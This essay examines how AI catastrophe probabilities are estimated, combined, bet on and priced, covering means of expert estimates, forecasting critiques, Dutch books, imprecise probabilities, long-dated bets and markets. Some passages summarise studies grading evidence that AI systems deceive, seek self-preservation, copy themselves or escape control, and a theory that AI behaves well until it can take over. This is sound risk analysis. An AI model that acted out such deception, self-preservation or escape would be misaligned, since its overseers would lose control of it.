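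The simulation is not what lowers the estimate. When the computer draws each step independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages:

E[X₁ × X₂ × … × X₆] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[X₆]

The ordinary average (the arithmetic mean) of the 5,000 totals should therefore be close to 18.7%. Using the geometric mean instead lowers the result to 1.6%.

Two experts are enough to show the difference. One says 10% and the other says 0.1%.

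- Arithmetic mean: (10% + 0.1%) / 2 = 5.05%
- Geometric mean: √(0.10 × 0.001) = 1%

If one expert puts the probability at 10% and another at 0.1%, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is 5.05%. The geometric mean is 1%, which is halfway between them in ratios because 10% is ten times 1% and 0.1% is a tenth of it. The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only if everyone agrees.

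The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two experts is right and nobody knows which. Suppose one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 0.1%. If each were right about 1,000 of 2,000 worlds, there would be 100 catastrophes in the more dangerous half and one in the safer half, for an overall rate of 5.05%. An insurer who charged 1% of the insured value in every world would go bankrupt, because the premiums would cover only 20 of the 101 losses.

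The geometric mean is easier to justify when both experts have looked at the same evidence and misjudged it by some factor, one too high and the other too low. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p), also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the estimates are combined. Suppose a discovery multiplies both experts' odds by ten. The arithmetic mean of their new probabilities is 26.8%, but averaging their old probabilities and then applying the discovery gives 34.7%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9.5% in either order.

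Bates treats the simulated totals as possible worlds and concludes that humanity more likely than not lives in one where the risk is below 3%. If the totals are possible worlds, the chance of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, so anyone setting a price should use a figure near 18.7%. Bates partly concedes this by allowing that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds. The essay is more convincing on why the spread of the totals matters. If the risk is either very low or very high, an average may suit neither case, and finding out which is real could save a lot of money or many lives.

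Even the spread is partly a product of the method, because the computer combines answers from people who disagree. Mixing Wallace's answers with the anonymous reviewer's could produce an imaginary forecaster who gives 90% to the arrival of APS systems and 95% to serious damage, which makes 86% for the two steps together. It could also produce one who gives 10% to each, which makes 1%. Both real reviewers gave the two steps together about 9%. Bates admits that the method fails when the answers to different steps are related, and the essay offers no finished solution.

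### Whether anyone can check the answer

Splitting one guess into six makes it easier to discuss but doesn't make any of the six correct. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can currently justify such a probability to a sceptic. The essay appeared in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They consider three ways a forecaster might try to justify one.

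One way to estimate a probability is induction, or counting past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. Political events are harder to match with past cases. When forecasters asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

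The probability of an asteroid impact can be deduced, or calculated from a theory of how the event comes about. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust a large impact would throw up. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters have tried to estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this leaves out loss of control altogether. Carlsmith's inputs are personal judgments, as he says himself, although multiplying them together makes his calculation look deductive.

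That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster's good record might make such estimates more trustworthy, but a record in predicting elections or wars may not carry over to AI catastrophe, and neither side in the 2022 tournament was clearly more accurate on nearer-term questions about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical argument that forecasting records cannot expose people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports it unless it is below 1%, in which case he reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The forecasters answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. An organiser would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score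 under the squared penalty used in tournaments, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, another common rule.

The argument is weaker than it seems because those huge numbers assume that the forecasters answer different questions, in which case luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the same calculation with the squared penalty needs only about 80,000 forecasts. If all the questions concern events with probabilities below 1%, about a thousand are enough. In a simpler test, someone who gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and sees none of them happen has probably been overestimating, since the chance of that result would be about 5% if the estimates were right. Forecasters don't have 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the underlying problem is again the missing reference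 class.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the true risk turns out to be negligible. They don't object to forecasting the risk as an academic exercise, and they welcome forecasts of nearer events, such as effects on jobs.

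### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make predictions anyway, and that their meaning is unclear when they use words instead of numbers, because one person may say "negligible" where another would say 1%. She also argued that a series of forecasts can be useful even when no single one is reliable. For example, on 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They gave 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion began. During that time, newspapers carried confident predictions that Russia would not invade.

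Ukraine is a weak comparison in one respect, because the outcome was known within weeks and anyone could then score the forecasts. For a better example, Hickman imagines a sceptic who gives AI catastrophe one chance in a million and a worried person who gives it 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had expected an attack, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The size of each change shows what that person had believed about the world.

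The sceptic's numbers are not quite consistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" and then "somewhat less unlikely".

Aryeh Englander objected, in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI development as well as the case for it. This objection seems the hardest to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone could know that. They say in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it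 doesn't follow from anything about probability. Someone who thinks the burden should fall on those who impose a risk on everyone else could accept all their statistics and still favor the opposite policy.

### When evidence does not settle the matter

The LessWrong essay on unprecedented catastrophes calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific approach would arrive at roughly the same figure from the available evidence. It argues that the probability of AI catastrophe is not canonical, and that forecasters who start far apart will not converge on it as evidence comes in, although they normally do on other questions.

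The argument rests on Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival theory is true. Suppose one theory predicts that AI will behave well until it is strong enough to take over, and the other predicts that institutions will keep it safe. Both predict that no takeover has happened yet, so another year without one has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes anyone's odds. Even if each year's evidence were 10% more probable under the first theory, someone who initially gave that theory a 1% probability would take about 48 years to reach 50%.

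The essay adds that some evidence can widen disagreement. When a new model finds many security flaws, people with different theories may revise their estimates of the risk in opposite directions, so their disagreement can fluctuate for decades without shrinking. This leaves a range of defensible probabilities, and betting theory can treat the lower and upper ends as separate buying and selling prices.

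"Permanent loss of humanity's potential" means that humanity never recovers, and no finite stretch of history can confirm that, since recovery might come later. This is a problem for estimates of permanent disempowerment, including Carlsmith's, but it hardly affects estimates of extinction, because anyone simulating the future could recognise extinction when the last human died.

A critic on LessWrong replied that the world is full of relevant evidence. In the critic's view, people who argue about AI doom are arguing about algorithms, economics and politics, all of which can be studied now, and an ideal reasoner with enough patience could settle the question. The essayist answered that the amount of evidence doesn't matter if both theories predict it equally well.

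The answer is correct as far as it goes, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that both theories predict the evidence equally well. Some versions of the theories make different predictions that researchers can test, such as whether training removes deception or only teaches a model to hide it. The author's own remedy, agreeing in advance on early signs that would count for one side or the other, requires such differences. So the argument is a good explanation of why another uneventful year should change few minds, but a much weaker reason to think that only a catastrophe could change them.

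Two magazine-style critiques from 2026 approach the problem through ordinary science. The Cosmos Institute takes its standard from John Graunt's death records, and Carlsmith's estimate meets half of it. Anyone can repeat his multiplication, but there are no records in which to look up his 40%. The RAND study of nuclear war, which Breakthrough Journal cites, suggests another approach, in which researchers would examine one by one the ways AI might kill everyone. They might well rule some out, but they could not rule out methods nobody had thought of, and a study of deaths would miss a takeover that left people alive.

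### Ratings and pathways instead of a number

Two publications of October 2026 try to describe the risk without giving a probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the quality of evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each test measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed any of these checks counted as "speculative". The rest could make a property weakly or highly plausible or implausible.

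They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that evidence exists but has serious gaps. They stress that the term does not mean "unlikely". Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two studies of self-copying gave conflicting evidence, so that property was rated "speculative".

The grades also depend on judgment. Situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, was graded "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". The overall verdict covers only AI systems that actively seek power, so it leaves out loss of control caused by people handing over too many decisions.

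A regulator would have to use this scale carefully. The studies cover systems released up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues describe as a generation behind. Evidence about the most dangerous abilities may also never earn the top grade, "highly plausible", because no responsible researcher would release an AI onto the internet to see whether it could spread and survive there. A government that waited for that grade might not act until after control was lost.

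The rubric also has no way of combining the eight properties into a route to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes such routes without using grades. It separates the ways a disaster could start, including misaligned AI, human misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers, from three possible endings, which are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Barriers such as testing, containment, intervention and recovery lie between the start and the end. An acute disaster requires the harm to spread, people to fail to stop it, and recovery to fail. Disempowerment could instead happen gradually, as people hand over decisions until they cannot realistically take them back.

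Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every link in such a chain needs evidence of its own. Proof that an AI can break into computers, for example, is not proof that humanity couldn't recover from the attack. They reject any single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access, because misuse can be deadly with a system that has little autonomy. They do define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control,

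G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

but they add that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is a way of organising questions and not something to calculate.

Keeping the pathways apart addresses a weakness in Carlsmith's calculation, which follows one main pathway and can only give a lower bound for the rest. Calculating a total would still require a probability for each pathway and some idea of how far they overlap. Five independent pathways with a 1% chance each would give a total of 4.9%, but the total would be only 1% if all five described the same failure. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no such figures. A developer could use their analysis to find an untested barrier, but not to work out whether testing it would be worth a six-month delay.

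## What betting theory says about pricing a catastrophe

Surveys and calculations produce probabilities, which someone still has to convert into prices. Betting theory is the most direct way to do this because it treats a degree of belief as a price from the start. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the idea in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on it in *La prévision* (1937).

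On this view, having a credence of q in a claim means being willing to either buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and letting the other party choose which. Like a child who cuts a cake knowing that another child will pick the first slice, the person has a reason to be fair, because the other party can sell if the price is too high and buy if it is too low.

Bets have an advantage over survey answers because they require people to act. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, the philosopher Jean Baccelli (2015) describes betting as a minimal form of action, since the bettor tries only to profit from how the world goes, not to change it.

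### A guaranteed loss

The philosopher Alan Hajek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees a loss. De Finetti called credences coherent if no set of bets at prices matching those credences is a Dutch book. Ramsey mentioned Dutch books only in passing, but they became the basis of the standard argument that credences should obey the rules of probability.

Suppose a forecaster prices a $100 ticket on "catastrophe through loss of control" at $10, and a $100 ticket on "any AI catastrophe" at $5. (These prices match the median probabilities in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although separate groups of researchers gave the two estimates.) A trader sells the forecaster the first ticket for $10 and buys the second from the forecaster for $5. The forecaster is now $5 down, with both bets still unsettled.

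| Outcome | Forecaster collects | Forecaster pays out | Total, including the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| Catastrophe through loss of control | $100 | $100 | −$5 |
| AI catastrophe of another kind | $0 | $100 | −$105 |

The forecaster loses at least $5 whatever happens. They have already lost the difference between the two prices, and the payouts can't recover it, because whenever they collect on the loss-of-control ticket, they must also pay out on the general ticket. The same proof works whenever the loss-of-control ticket is priced above the general one.

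If the forecaster also prices a third ticket, "AI catastrophe of another kind", at $3, the trader can sell the forecaster both specific tickets for a total of $13 and buy the general one for $5. The general ticket and exactly one specific ticket pay if there is an AI catastrophe, and none pays if there isn't, so the payouts cancel and the forecaster loses $8 either way. If the general ticket cost more than $13, the trader would make all three trades in the opposite direction. The forecaster avoids a sure loss only if the general ticket costs $13, the sum of the two specific prices. This is the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up.

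The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives similar proofs for the other basic rules. It also covers the converse, which two mathematicians proved independently in 1955. If prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Without this result the argument would be much weaker, because people who obeyed the rules might still be open to a guaranteed loss.

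### What the loss proves

The forecaster can avoid this loss by refusing to trade, and may never meet a clever trader. They may instead meet a careless one who takes the wrong side of both bets, which leaves the forecaster at least $5 richer. Hajek calls this reverse case a "Czech book" and asks why a possible sure loss should count against incoherence if a possible sure gain doesn't count in its favour.

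Hajek's own answer is to let people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent person can then make a sure gain too, for example by buying a ticket on an event for $40 and a ticket against it for $50, when one of the two must pay $100. But only an incoherent person can be led to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

Incoherent probabilities can seem reasonable. A mathematician who gives a conjecture a 50% chance of being true breaks the rules of probability on a strict reading, which requires 100% for a necessary truth and 0% for a necessary falsehood. But it would be odd to demand certainty before the mathematician has seen a proof. A forecaster who rates a catastrophe through loss of control as more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind has no such excuse, because the first is obviously a case of the second.

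The trade is best understood as exposing a mistake that existed before any money changed hands. David Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* compares being more confident of P than of "P or Q" with believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". Most people would call the second a logical error, even in someone who never gambles. I think this version of the argument, which needs no trader, is the strongest.

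### A dollar after the catastrophe

A ticket that pays $100 only after human extinction is worth nothing, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be alive to collect. Even someone 99% sure of extinction should be willing to sell it for one cent. Its price is zero for optimists and pessimists alike, unless the sceptic pays in advance.

The problem also arises when people survive. Baccelli imagines a political expert who thinks a certain candidate will win an election, but sees his victory as an irreversible disaster after which no payoff would matter to her. She won't pay anything for a bet on him, so an observer who infers her beliefs from her bets will conclude that she thinks the candidate has no chance.

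A short calculation gives the general rule. Let p be a person's credence in a catastrophe and q the price they would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. An extra dollar is worth a to them after the catastrophe and b without it. The buyer gains 1 − q dollars in the first case and loses q dollars in the second, so the ticket is fairly priced when

p·a·(1 − q) = (1 − p)·b·q

Solving for the price gives

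q = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If a and b are equal, they cancel and the price is p. If p is 10% and money is worth a tenth as much after the catastrophe, the price is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1%. The formula assumes the ticket is too small to change how much its owner values a dollar. The table gives the price of a $100 ticket for three credences.

| Worth of a dollar after the catastrophe, relative to its worth without one | Credence 1% | Credence 10% | Credence 50% |
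|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | $9.17 | $52.63 | $90.91 |
| The same | $1.00 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| A tenth | $0.10 | $1.10 | $9.09 |
| A hundredth | $0.01 | $0.11 | $0.99 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A price of about $1 could therefore come from someone who thinks the risk is 1%, 10% or 50%. The price can also be too high. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss because they need money more after a fire, and a catastrophe that left people alive but poor could raise the price in the same way. The price could also be too high if AI would otherwise go well and make everyone so rich that an extra dollar hardly mattered.

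A person's other assets can also distort the price they put on a bet. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, argue that utilities can affect the probabilities people state through more than the bet's payoffs. Suppose an AI company's employee thinks there is a 20% chance of a government ban that would wipe out the value of their shares. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to them after the ban, they should be willing to pay up to about $33 for a ticket that pays $100 if the ban happens. This matters in practice because the people who know most about AI often own shares in AI companies.

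Even the size of the prize can change which event a person prefers to bet on. In a case that goes back to a letter from the economist Robert Aumann, a Mr Smith gives his wife a 50% chance of surviving an operation. Baccelli supposes that her death would make him more cautious, so that a sum of money would be worth only its square root to him. If the prize is 100, he would rather bet on some event with a 10% chance that can happen only if she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × √100 = 5). If the prize is 9, he prefers to bet on her death, by 1.5 to 0.9. His beliefs are the same in both cases, but someone inferring them from his bets would reach opposite conclusions about which event he thinks more likely.

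The forecaster who priced loss of control above AI catastrophe in general still made a mistake, because loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe. Each kind adds to the price of the general ticket in proportion to its probability and the value of money after it. A kind that makes money worthless adds nothing to the price, but it doesn't lower it either. The exception would be a person who wanted less money after the catastrophe, such as Baccelli's example of a Mr Smith who would give up worldly things for prayer.

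Baccelli concludes that recovering beliefs in these cases requires information about preferences that go beyond actual choices. For example, someone who pays $1.10 for the ticket could say what they would pay for it if a fair coin decided whether the catastrophe happened. An answer of $9.09 would mean that money is worth a tenth as much to them after a catastrophe, and the formula would then give their real credence as 10%. But nobody can offer them the coin toss, so the questioner has to rely on what they say, which bets were meant to avoid.

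### Three different complaints

People who say that a catastrophe probability can't be a price may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

- **The credences are incoherent.** A person quotes $10 for loss of control and $5 for any AI catastrophe. They have made a mistake and can correct it by changing at least one number.
- **The credences are coherent, but prices don't reveal them.** A person gives extinction a 10% chance and pays nothing for a ticket on it. They have made no mistake, and an observer who wants to know their credence should ask them.
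- **There is no single credence.** A person says the chance is somewhere between 0.1% and 20% and, after thinking hard, has no reason to pick a number inside that range.

A price of zero for a ticket that pays out on extinction does not show whether the buyer's beliefs are consistent. A person can also lack a single definite credence in extinction without being confused or inconsistent, although de Finetti's theory does not allow for this.

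### A range instead of a number

The worry that belief is too vague for exact numbers is older than betting theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the mathematician George Boole, who in 1854 called it "unphilosophical" to claim that an expectation, as an emotion, could be measured numerically. De Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the statistician C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley developed this challenge into a full theory in 1991.

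In Walley's theory, each person has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price for a bet. Consider someone whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.1% to 20%, roughly the range between the median sceptic and the median worried participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study. Assuming for simplicity that a dollar is worth the same with or without the catastrophe, this person will pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and will sell one for $20 or more. At prices in between, they will do neither.

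Anna Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes such a state of mind as a set of probability functions that each obey the usual rules. The set works rather like a committee that trades only when every member approves. At $5, the member who puts the probability at 0.1% blocks buying, and the member who puts it at 20% blocks selling.

A wide range also protects against Dutch books. The trader in the earlier example needs someone who will pay more for the loss-of-control ticket than they charge for the general one. The trader can't exploit a person who pays at most $4 for the loss-of-control ticket and charges at least $12 for the general one, even if that person would put loss of control at "about 10%" and any catastrophe at "about 5%" when pressed for single numbers.

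Ranges can make a deal impossible in a negotiation. With exact credences, any disagreement leaves room for a trade, as it did between the imagined safety team at 1% and product team at 0.1%. With ranges, the buyer's highest price has to exceed the seller's lowest. If a bet pays $100 in a catastrophe, someone with a range of 5% to 20% will pay up to $5 for it, and someone with a range of 0.01% to 0.5% will sell it for 50 cents or more, so they can trade at any price in between. If the seller's range went up to 6%, the seller would want at least $6, and they couldn't agree on a price.

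Two parties with the same range of probabilities can't trade either. Suppose an AI company wants $100 million of cover against a disaster, and it and its insurer both put the chance at 0.1% to 20%. The company's true maximum price is $100,000, and the insurer's true minimum is $20 million. An insurer's refusal to sell this cover for $5 million would ordinarily show that it believes the chance is above 5%, but here it shows only that the insurer can't rule that out. A mediator could propose splitting the difference at about $10 million, but nothing in either side's beliefs makes that price fairer than $2 million.

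### The Bayesian reply

De Finetti thought ranges described incomplete knowledge of a belief, not a different kind of belief. He and the statistician Leonard Savage answered Smith in 1962, and *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) recounts their arguments. One is an analogy with a triangle whose longest side is 10 and whose shortest is 6. Its area could be anything from about 16.6 to 28.6, but the triangle still has a definite area, which is unknown only because no one has measured the third side.

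The analogy with a triangle's third side assumes without proof that a person has an exact credence to measure, and a person may not have one. De Finetti admitted that real people would not accept all the bets his theory required. He regarded the exact bettor as an idealisation, like exact lengths in physics.

He also complained that ranges widen when people combine them. If a doctor has an 80% to 95% chance of visiting a patient, and a visit has a 25% to 40% chance of curing the patient, the chance of a visit and a cure is 20% to 38%. Ranges do widen this way, which is why Carlsmith's six premises gave such a wide total when all of them varied together. But this is a weak argument for exact numbers, because a narrow answer would be misleading if the inputs really are that uncertain.

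De Finetti and Savage's best-known example shows what abstaining from bets can cost. In Vicig and Seidenfeld's version, which updates the currency, a seller offers 100 tickets on an event, one at each whole-euro price from 1 to 100 euros, and another 100 against it at the same prices. Each winning ticket pays 100 euros. A person with an exact credence of 63% buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it. A person with a range of 53% to 73% buys only the 53 cheapest on it and the 27 cheapest against it. Whether or not the event happens, the person with the exact credence ends up 90 euros better off than the person with the range.

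The reason is that the person with an exact probability buys ten more tickets on each side. These 20 tickets cost 910 euros, and exactly ten of them must win, which pays 1,000 euros. Vicig and Seidenfeld rightly object that the example has the person with the range consider each ticket separately. If that person looked at the tickets together, they would see a certain profit of 90 euros, which is worth taking at every probability in the range, and would buy them too. The example is a good argument against deciding one ticket at a time, but not against having a range.

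A better argument for the Bayesian side is that some choices don't allow anyone to abstain. A person can decline a ticket and leave everything as it was, but a company with a finished model has to release it or hold it back, and holding it back also has consequences. Suppose the company thinks the benefits of a release would justify a risk of up to 2%, and it estimates the risk at between 0.1% and 20%. That range doesn't determine whether to release the model, but releasing it amounts to acting as if the risk were no higher than 2%.

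Several such decisions can expose an inconsistency. Suppose the company releases this model but holds back another that it considers equally risky, even though the second model's benefits are larger and would justify a risk of up to 3%. Swapping the two decisions would have brought more benefit at the same risk. To avoid this, the company needs a fixed minimum benefit for releasing models of that risk, and it then behaves as if it had a single credence.

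Defenders of ranges can accept all of this but say that the cut-off could come from a rule for choosing under uncertainty rather than from a belief. A cautious company might always act on the top of its range, 20%, and a bold one on the bottom, 0.1%. With identical evidence, they would act on risks that differ by a factor of 200. De Finetti and Savage suggested using the midpoint, which works well enough for a range like 53% to 73%. For 0.1% to 20%, the ordinary midpoint is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which is the midpoint in ratios, is about 1.4%. If the benefits justified a risk of up to 2%, a company using the ordinary midpoint would hold the model back, but one using the geometric mean would release it.

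## What bets, prediction markets and share prices show

Markets routinely turn vague and conflicting opinions into a single price. In 2026 Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, asked whether society could treat guesses about extinction the same way. People often dismiss a catastrophe probability because it is a subjective guess about something that can happen only once. Grace pointed out that a particular company can't go bankrupt hundreds of times either, yet investors still study the risk, guess and trade, and lenders and managers act on the exact share price that results.

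A bond shows how the guess gets into the price. Suppose a company promises to pay $100 in a year, lenders expect to recover $40 if it goes bankrupt, and a safe government bond pays 4%. Investors who put the chance of bankruptcy at 5%, and who care only about the average result, will pay

(0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $40) / 1.04 ≈ $93.27

Anyone who knows the price can run the calculation backwards and recover the 5%. (Real investors also want a reward for bearing risk, so the recovered figure is usually too high.)

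A reader replied to Grace that traders have money at stake, while most AI researchers who state a p(doom) do not. That is true, but a stake improves an estimate only if the person can profit from being right. Someone who correctly bets on a bankruptcy collects from someone who bet against it. A bet that pays out only after extinction is worthless, so to give the pessimist a stake, the other side has to pay first.

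### The bet paid in advance

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 as part of a bet. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives to 2030. The bet is in effect a loan that Yudkowsky never has to repay if humanity doesn't survive.

Let k be the repayment multiple, which is 2 here, and d the discount factor, meaning the value today of one inflation-adjusted dollar paid at the end. At a real interest rate of r (the rate after inflation) over T years, d = 1/(1 + r)^T. For each dollar received now, the pessimist owes k dollars if humanity survives. A pessimist whose credence in extinction is P breaks even when

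1 = (1 − P)·k·d

which gives

P = 1 − 1/(k·d)

Over 13 years at a real rate of 2%, d is about 0.77 and the break-even probability is about 35%. At 5%, d is about 0.53 and the break-even probability falls to about 6%. Above roughly 5.5%, $200 in 2030 is worth less than $100 in 2017, so Yudkowsky's side of the bet is a good deal even for a borrower, such as someone with credit card debt, who is certain that humanity will survive.

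The same formula applies to Caplan with his own interest rate. If he would otherwise have earned 5% a year after inflation, he gains only if the risk is below 6%. If he would have earned 2%, he gains if it is below 35%. So the bet measures the two men's other financial options as much as their beliefs.

### Ten thousand euros on the end of 2027

Vasco Grilo, a donor who had become sceptical about spending on existential risk, arranged a much larger bet with Greg Colbourn in 2024. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for US inflation. Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% once it arrived. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

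The multiple is the same as in Caplan's bet, but the period is only about three years and eight months, so interest matters less.

| Pessimist's real interest rate | Break-even probability, Caplan–Yudkowsky | Break-even probability, Grilo–Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | None needed | 29% |

Colbourn put the chance of extinction by the deadline at slightly under 50%, so he expected to lose a little money.

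Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Grilo announced the bet, objected that Colbourn could have borrowed the money instead. At 10% interest, a €10,000 loan would cost about €14,200 to repay at the end of 2027, much less than the €20,000 plus inflation he would owe under the bet, and he would repay neither if humanity went extinct. If such a loan is available, it is a better deal than the bet, however likely he thinks extinction is.

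Colbourn answered that banks had turned him down because his income was small and irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise, and he could lose the collateral if prices fell by half. He also expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived. Above all, he wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and he thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 could do far more good than twice as much at the end of 2027. Those are sensible reasons to take the bet, but they make it a worse measure of how likely he thought a catastrophe was, as one commenter complained, because a person who accepts a financial loss for publicity isn't revealing a probability.

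The two sides also had to worry about repayment. A pessimist takes the bet to have more money to spend before the catastrophe, but locking away €20,000 as security in order to receive €10,000 leaves him with less. Without security, the sceptic must trust someone who expects the world to end before the debt is due. Colbourn considered pledging his house, but he had heard that a court might not enforce the contract. Self-enforcing crypto contracts would have required him to tie up far more than he owed.

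Grilo went ahead on trust. He calculated that he needed about 60% of the promised money to beat the stock market, and he expected to get 90%. On those figures, he would have gained at any extinction risk below about a third. Someone who thought the risk was 30% could therefore have taken the same side as Grilo, whose estimate was nearly a million times lower.

### Doom markets and the survivors' discount

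A prediction market lets many people trade on the same question. Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, hosts markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by a given year. A "yes" share pays out if AI does, and a "no" share pays out if humanity survives.

Traders gain too little from betting against extinction to push the price of "yes" down to zero, where it might seem to belong. Suppose "yes" stands at 10% in a market that closes in 2100. A trader who is sure humanity will survive can buy "no" for 90 cents and receive a dollar 74 years later, a return of about 0.14% a year. Even if the market closed in three years, a trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay no more than 86 cents for "no", so the price of "yes" could stay at 14% even if every trader were sure humanity would survive.

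Some people also buy "yes" to make a statement, which is cheap with play money, or because they expect frightening news to raise the price before they sell. The price in such a market can reflect its users' mood quite well, but that is very different from estimating the risk.

Markets on events that come before a catastrophe look safer, but they have a related flaw. Consider a market on whether AI will fully automate AI research by 2030, with payment in 2031. Suppose traders give this a 50% chance. They also think that automation would bring a 40% chance of extinction before the payment date, and that there is no such risk without it. A "yes" share is useful to its owner only if automation happens and humanity survives, which has a probability of 30%. A "no" share is useful in the other 50% of cases. The market price of "yes" will therefore be

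0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 37.5%

An onlooker would think traders doubt that automation will happen, when in fact they fear it. In principle, the onlooker could work out the 40% risk of extinction by comparing the 37.5% with an honest unpaid forecast of 50%, but trading fees and ordinary disagreement could easily produce a gap of that size.

The flaw is worse when a government uses markets to choose between policies. Suppose one market forecasts the size of the economy if AI development pauses, another forecasts it if development continues, and each refunds its traders if its condition isn't met. Suppose also that a pause would lead to an economy of $50 trillion, while continuing would carry a 20% chance of extinction and otherwise lead to $60 trillion. Traders have no reason to care about bets that settle after their deaths, so the markets will forecast $50 trillion and $60 trillion, leaving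 out the risk of extinction that the government needs to know about. If extinction counts as an economy of zero, the average result of continuing is $48 trillion, less than with a pause.

### What interest rates would show

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a way round the settlement problem. They argued that if investors expected either doom or explosive growth from AI, long-term real interest rates should already be high. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be much richer soon, because an extra dollar will mean less to them later. In both cases borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings.

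Economists usually write the relationship as

r ≈ ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The table sets ρ at 1% and θ at 1.

| What investors expect | Implied real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3.0% |
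| 2% growth, 5% risk spread over 49 years (close to Carlsmith's 2021 estimate) | 3.1% |
| 2% growth, 10% risk over ten years | About 4.1% |
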